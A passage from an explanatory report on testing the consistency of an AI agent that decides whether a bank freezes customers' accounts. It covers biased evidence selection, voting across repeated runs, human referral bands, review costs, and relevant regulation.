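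An interested party can sway an agent without lying or rewording anything. Suppose a nephew who wants the account frozen checks ten kinds of transaction and reports one that looks odd. Each kind looks odd in 40% of thefts and 10% of innocent cases, so an odd transaction of a kind the bank had picked in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 4. But if the ten kinds are independent, the nephew will find at least one odd transaction in 99% of thefts and 65% of innocent cases, so his report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. It should raise an agent's credence in theft from 20% to 28%, but an agent that treated the kind of transaction as picked in advance would raise it to 50%.

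That agent could pass every test described so far, because the testers chose the facts without wanting a particular verdict. A test for this fault needs pairs of files that differ in who selected the evidence. For example, the nephew could report an odd transaction in one file, while the bank's routine check of that one kind of transaction finds it in the other.

Leaving facts out can change a verdict as effectively as choosing which ones to include. Kimi K2.5, for example, almost stopped reporting its concerns to investors when researchers removed several of the reasons for concern at once. A company with something to hide could remove evidence from its own files in the same way. The worst-case figure should therefore cover combinations of deletions as well as single ones.

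### Voting among repeated runs

The simplest way to reduce self-disagreement is to run the agent several times and take the majority verdict. If the agent freezes an account in 90% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two majority verdicts, each from five runs, disagree 1.7% of the time. This takes five times as much computing and adds some delay.

Voting does little for files on which the agent is nearly undecided. At a verdict rate of 55%, five runs per vote reduce self-disagreement only from 49.5% to 48.3%. Voting can also make neutral edits flip verdicts much more often. Suppose a change of wording moves the rate of freezing from 60% to 40%. Single runs before and after the change differ 52% of the time, majorities of five 57%, and majorities of 101 about 96%. The vote removes the chance variation that had partly hidden the effect of the wording, so the verdicts customers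 get depend almost completely on the wording.

Voting across several paraphrases of the file is better because it also averages out some of the effect of wording. It can't correct a mistake that occurs with every paraphrase, and adding agents that use the same model doesn't solve this problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together, so a tester can't calculate a group's reliability by multiplying the agents' individual failure rates.

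### Asking for more information

When a case is close, calling the customer may reduce the expected loss more than any number of reruns would. Suppose again that she confirms the transfers 90% of the time if there is no theft and 10% of the time if there is. At a 75% credence in theft, either verdict has an expected loss of 0.75, where a missed theft counts as 1. If the agent calls first and acts on the answer, the expected loss falls to 0.15, so the call is worth making unless it is more than 0.6 times as bad as a missed theft.

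The same call is useless at 97%, since the agent should freeze the account even if the customer confirms the transfers, and at 20%, since it should leave the account alone even if she denies them. Her answer can change the right verdict only in files between about 25% and 96%, and it is most useful at the threshold. A bank can test whether its agent asks in the right files by checking where in this range the calls fall.

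Asking the customer has risks that the arithmetic doesn't include. The thief may empty the account before the customer answers, or may be the one who picks up the phone. Some people ask for more information without being prompted. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four participants said that they needed to know more before they could make a firm judgment, and that the answer might change their first one. An agent that can only say "freeze" or "leave alone" can't ask for more information, so a forced choice may record a flip where a sensible person would have delayed the decision.

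### Referring close cases to a person

Suppose the agent freezes an account at a credence of 80% or above, leaves it alone below 70%, and refers everything in between to a member of staff. If credences are evenly spread, it refers 10% of files. The quarrel between the neighbour and the acquaintance, which divides the odds by 1.6, takes a file from 80% to 71%, so the agent now refers the file instead of dropping it. An edit that multiplies the odds by 1.6 takes a file just under 70% only to 79%, so the agent refers that file too. Neither edit can switch the verdict directly between permitting and prohibiting a freeze.

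When the odds are divided by 1.6, the referral band eliminates complete reversals but roughly doubles the total flip rate, from 7.8% of verdicts to 15.4%. Of all files, 6.5% move from a freeze to a referral and 8.9% from a referral to being left alone. The total flip rate alone would make the band look like a mistake, so a tester should count complete reversals separately from changes to or from a referral.

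This band prevents reversals only from modest edits, those that change the odds by a factor of up to 1.7. To prevent reversals from a change by a factor of 4, a band around the same threshold would have to run from 60% to 86%, and the agent would refer 26% of files. A band also shouldn't prevent every reversal. When the neighbour withdraws her report, the credence drops from 80% to 50%, and the agent ought to release the account without waiting for anyone.

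Staff time is the main cost. Referring 10% of 10,000 files a day means 1,000 referrals, which would keep more than 30 people busy at fifteen minutes each. Real files are probably less evenly spread. If only 5% of them lie between 65% and 85%, the agent refers about 250 a day.

What the bank gets for this depends on what the reviewers can find out. A reviewer who sees only the same file can't do better on average than an agent that weighs it correctly. A reviewer who can call the customer or visit her can. If a review always revealed the truth and cost *r*, referring a file would be better than either verdict whenever

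$$r < c \quad \text{and} \quad r < 3(1-c)$$

where *c* is the credence in theft. A review that cost 0.6 of a missed theft would justify a band from 60% to 80%, and one that cost 0.3 would justify a band from 30% to 90%. The width of the band should come from this calculation, not from a wish to report fewer reversals.

The retests show that reviewers are inconsistent too, and a band sends them the hardest files. If two reviewers independently judge the same sample of referrals, the bank can measure how often they disagree and whether the band has reduced the inconsistency or only moved it to the reviewers.

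The agent must also refer the right files to a person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models further training that made them agree with people more and say more often that they were undecided, but the models still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. A higher referral rate therefore doesn't show that an agent refers the right files. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This rule is sensible, but an agent that referred every file would never fail under it, so a bank that adopts it also needs a limit on referrals.

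### Standards and law

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the best-known American framework sets a maximum flip rate. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate". Developers must also state the accuracy of such a system in its instructions. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they may not apply to the bank's agent, because the Act's category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

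The American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Pan and colleagues describe it as guidance for organising the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A newer NIST draft describes how to design an evaluation in four stages, from setting objectives to questioning the evidence. FINRA's rule on holds likewise requires a reasonable belief in exploitation but specifies no probability.

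Other industries do set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which is impractical, so engineers also analyze how each part can fail. Nuclear regulators similarly model thousands of possible failures in a reactor. A language model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so a bank has to rely much more on tests, and tests of a practical size can support only modest claims. As with audits of edits, it takes about 300 independent cases without a miss to show that an agent misses fewer than 1% of decisive edits, and about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 0.1%.

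Pan and colleagues propose a form for reliability claims instead of a number. Each claim should define what counts as a failure, specify the conditions under which the system will operate, and give evidence from those conditions. The bank's claim might read: "On English-language files about customers over 70, the agent released the account in all 300 cases where a withdrawn report removed the grounds for a freeze." A reader can see what the test covered and ask about the files it left out, such as those in other languages.

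The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, its prompt, its tools or its workflow requires a new test of whatever it might affect. If the developer updates the model every month, the bank may have to pay for twelve tests a year, and it should include that expense in the cost of using the agent.
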